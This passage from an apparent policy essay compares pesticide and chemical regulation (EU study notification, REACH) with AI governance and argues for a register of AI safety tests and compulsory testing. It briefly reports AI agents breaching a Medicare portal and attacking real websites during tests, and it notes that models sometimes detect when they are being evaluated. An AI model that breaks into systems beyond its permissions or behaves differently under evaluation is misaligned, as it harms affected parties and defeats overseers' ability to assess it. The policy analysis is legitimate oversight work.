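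Collecting unredacted reports in one place would create a target for thieves, so reviewers could read the most sensitive pages on the developer's premises, as some proposals for outside audits suggest. This remedy would need the least new law, because developers already have to justify their redactions and keep the originals. The law would still have to give reviewers the power to reject a bad justification.

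### A register of studies

A regulator cannot demand a study that it doesn't know exists. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides in the European Union*, a 2023 paper by the Swedish researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén, showed how this had happened with pesticides. They looked for studies of whether pesticides harm the developing brain. Researchers running such studies typically expose pregnant rats and then examine the behaviour and brains of their young.

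Companies had given US regulators 35 such studies for which Mie and Rudén could also examine a matching European file. The companies had not disclosed nine of these studies (26%) to the EU authorities. Mie and Rudén judged that seven of the nine had affected, or could have affected, how the EU regulated the pesticide. Manufacturers replied that they had done the studies to meet American requirements, but that does not explain why European officials should have assessed the same pesticides without them.

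Outsiders discovered the nine studies because they could compare separate files held by two governments. If no American regulator had asked for the studies, Mie and Rudén would have had nothing to compare with the European files.

The EU later tried to solve this problem with Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021. More than a million people had signed a petition against the weedkiller glyphosate that demanded that authorities, not manufacturers, commission the safety studies. Under the regulation, manufacturers still commission most studies but must announce them beforehand.

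A company that commissions a study to support an application must now tell the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the planned dates. The laboratory must notify EFSA too. EFSA then compares the application with the notifications. If a study is missing without a good reason, EFSA treats the application as invalid. The company faces a six-month delay even after it supplies the study. That delay may hurt a company waiting to sell a product more than a modest fine would.

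The regulation covers studies done to support an EU application, so a company could still argue that it doesn't apply to a study run only for American regulators. The manufacturers gave a similar explanation for the nine missing studies.

An AI register could work similarly. Before a major risk evaluation, the developer would record the question, the model, the number of trials, whether the safeguards would be on, and what result would count as alarming. Afterwards, it would file the outcome or explain why it had stopped the test. The entries could stay sealed until the model's release so that competitors did not learn about the model early. EFSA likewise publishes its notifications only after it receives the application.

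The imaginary AI developer might run a test that a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the developer runs the test five times, independently, and publishes only the best result, the chance that at least one run looks safe is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

The system card would show readers one reassuring test, while a register would show them five tests, four of which probably went badly.

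Developers run too many tests to register them all. An engineer may try dozens of small variations in an afternoon, and much useful research starts without a clear question. The register should therefore cover only tests that a developer uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release or to use widely inside the company. A developer that wanted to cite an unregistered test could register a repeat of it, as scientists do when they confirm an exploratory finding.

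A developer could still run a test informally, dislike the result and never register it. The EU reduces this risk by requiring laboratories to file notices, but AI developers run many of their tests themselves. Outside evaluators could file notices too, and auditors could compare the register with the company's computing records. Regulators in different countries could also compare the files they receive, as Mie and Rudén did. According to Herbosch, the AI Act already allows the EU to share some information with foreign authorities.

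SB 53 contains nothing like a register of tests. A small trial of one would be worthwhile, because registering tests would take little work and would reveal selective reporting that no incident-reporting law can detect. But making registration a condition of releasing a model would be premature while no one knows how well auditors can find unregistered tests.

### No data, no market

Reporting rules and registers work only if somebody runs a study. The EU's main chemical law, REACH, addresses this. Since 2007 it has required companies to register any substance they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year. Without registration they cannot legally sell it, a principle known as "no data, no market". Companies must provide more information as the quantity increases, from basic properties to long-term animal studies. Before running the more demanding animal tests, a company must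 send a proposal to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).

Under REACH, regulators do not have to find evidence of risk before a company must produce data, as they did under the original TSCA. Companies that register the same substance must also share the results of animal tests and divide the cost, so that the same tests are not repeated on more animals.

Companies have submitted files on more than 20,000 substances under REACH, but many of the files are poor. ECHA found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of those it checked in 2018. It tends to pick files that look deficient, so the share among all registrations is lower. Companies could still sell the chemicals in these deficient files, because ECHA issues a registration number after confirming only that a file is complete and judges the quality of its contents later, if at all. The EU originally required ECHA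 to examine 5% of the files in each tonnage band and raised the target to 20% in 2020.

Companies often avoided a new test by arguing that data on a similar substance were good enough. This can be sensible, since related molecules often behave alike, but ECHA has rejected many such arguments for lack of evidence. An AI developer makes the same kind of argument when it assumes a new model is no more dangerous than the last one.

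### Whether compulsory tests stop companies from looking away

*METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, PulseAugur's summary of a METR post, says METR has acknowledged that disclosure could lead developers to avoid discovering risks. Suppose a test costs a developer $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a danger. If knowing about the danger early would save the company $30 million, the expected benefit is $3 million, so the company runs the test.

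Now suppose the company must report any danger it finds, and that the report would cost it $25 million in delays and lost customers. This adds 10% of $25 million, or $2.5 million, to the expected cost of the test. The test now costs $3.5 million and brings in $3 million, so a company that cares only about money doesn't run it. A penalty of more than $500,000 for skipping the test would make it worth running, if the company was sure to be caught. So would a safe harbour that reduced the cost of reporting below $20 million.

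The law would also have to specify how good the test must be. The company might find a $100,000 test that has only a 2% chance of finding the danger. The expected benefit and the expected cost, including the cost of a possible report, are then both $600,000. The company breaks even on this weak test but loses $500,000 on the good one, so it chooses the weak test and still complies with a rule that merely requires testing. ECHA found roughly this problem in its files. Compulsory testing addresses METR's concern only if somebody competent also checks the tests.

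SB 53 mostly lets developers choose how to assess catastrophic risk, but they must describe their method and follow it. LawAI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns about internal use by assessing that risk less thoroughly. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

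A literal "no data, no market" rule would also come too late for some AI risks. Chemicals can harm factory workers before they are sold, but unsold AI models can also do damage far away by breaking into computers. An internal agent breached the Medicare portal, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face incident. Tests should therefore be required before a company uses a powerful model extensively inside its own business, as well as before release.

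### Cost, security and premature standards

Good tests can be expensive. A trial in which novices attempt laboratory work needs people, supervision and weeks of time, and a company that releases a new model every few months may have to delay a release to finish it. The three state laws place most of their duties on large developers, and compulsory testing that did the same would largely spare small companies the expense. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million trial would cost 0.2% of that revenue. Delay is a stronger objection to compulsory testing than expense, especially if rivals abroad do not have to wait.

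REACH's cost-sharing rule would help less with AI. Two chemical companies can share a toxicity study because they sell the same molecule, but AI developers sell different models, and each model needs its own test results. Developers could still share test methods and warnings about common weaknesses. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a voluntary agreement to do this since March 2025. LawAI's proposal would let California send confidential alerts to other developers exposed to the same problem, including those outside the Forum.

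Compulsory tests could also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. The Hugging Face incident began as a test, and models have also attacked real websites during outside evaluations. Without proper isolation and monitoring, the companies that test most thoroughly might also have the most accidents. A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities should therefore require these precautions and give testers enough time to arrange them.

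It is harder to know which tests to require. Toxicologists have internationally agreed methods for many animal studies, but a test can become too easy for AI models within months, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Ziosi and colleagues warn that governments could entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, but could leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. Naming today's benchmarks in a statute would probably entrench an ineffective policy.

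Lawmakers could specify the questions a developer must answer, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack without human help, and let a technical agency update the accepted test methods. The developer would have to explain why its test was strong enough to find the danger if it existed, and an outside reviewer could reject the explanation. Developers could pay for the testing while an independent body modelled on the Health Effects Institute chose the testers.

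Such a rule would be less precise than REACH and easier to dispute in court. But it would stop developers from responding to questions about a known danger by saying they had never tested for it. Compulsory testing in this form is worth adopting for the gravest risks, provided governments hire enough qualified reviewers before developers start submitting files.
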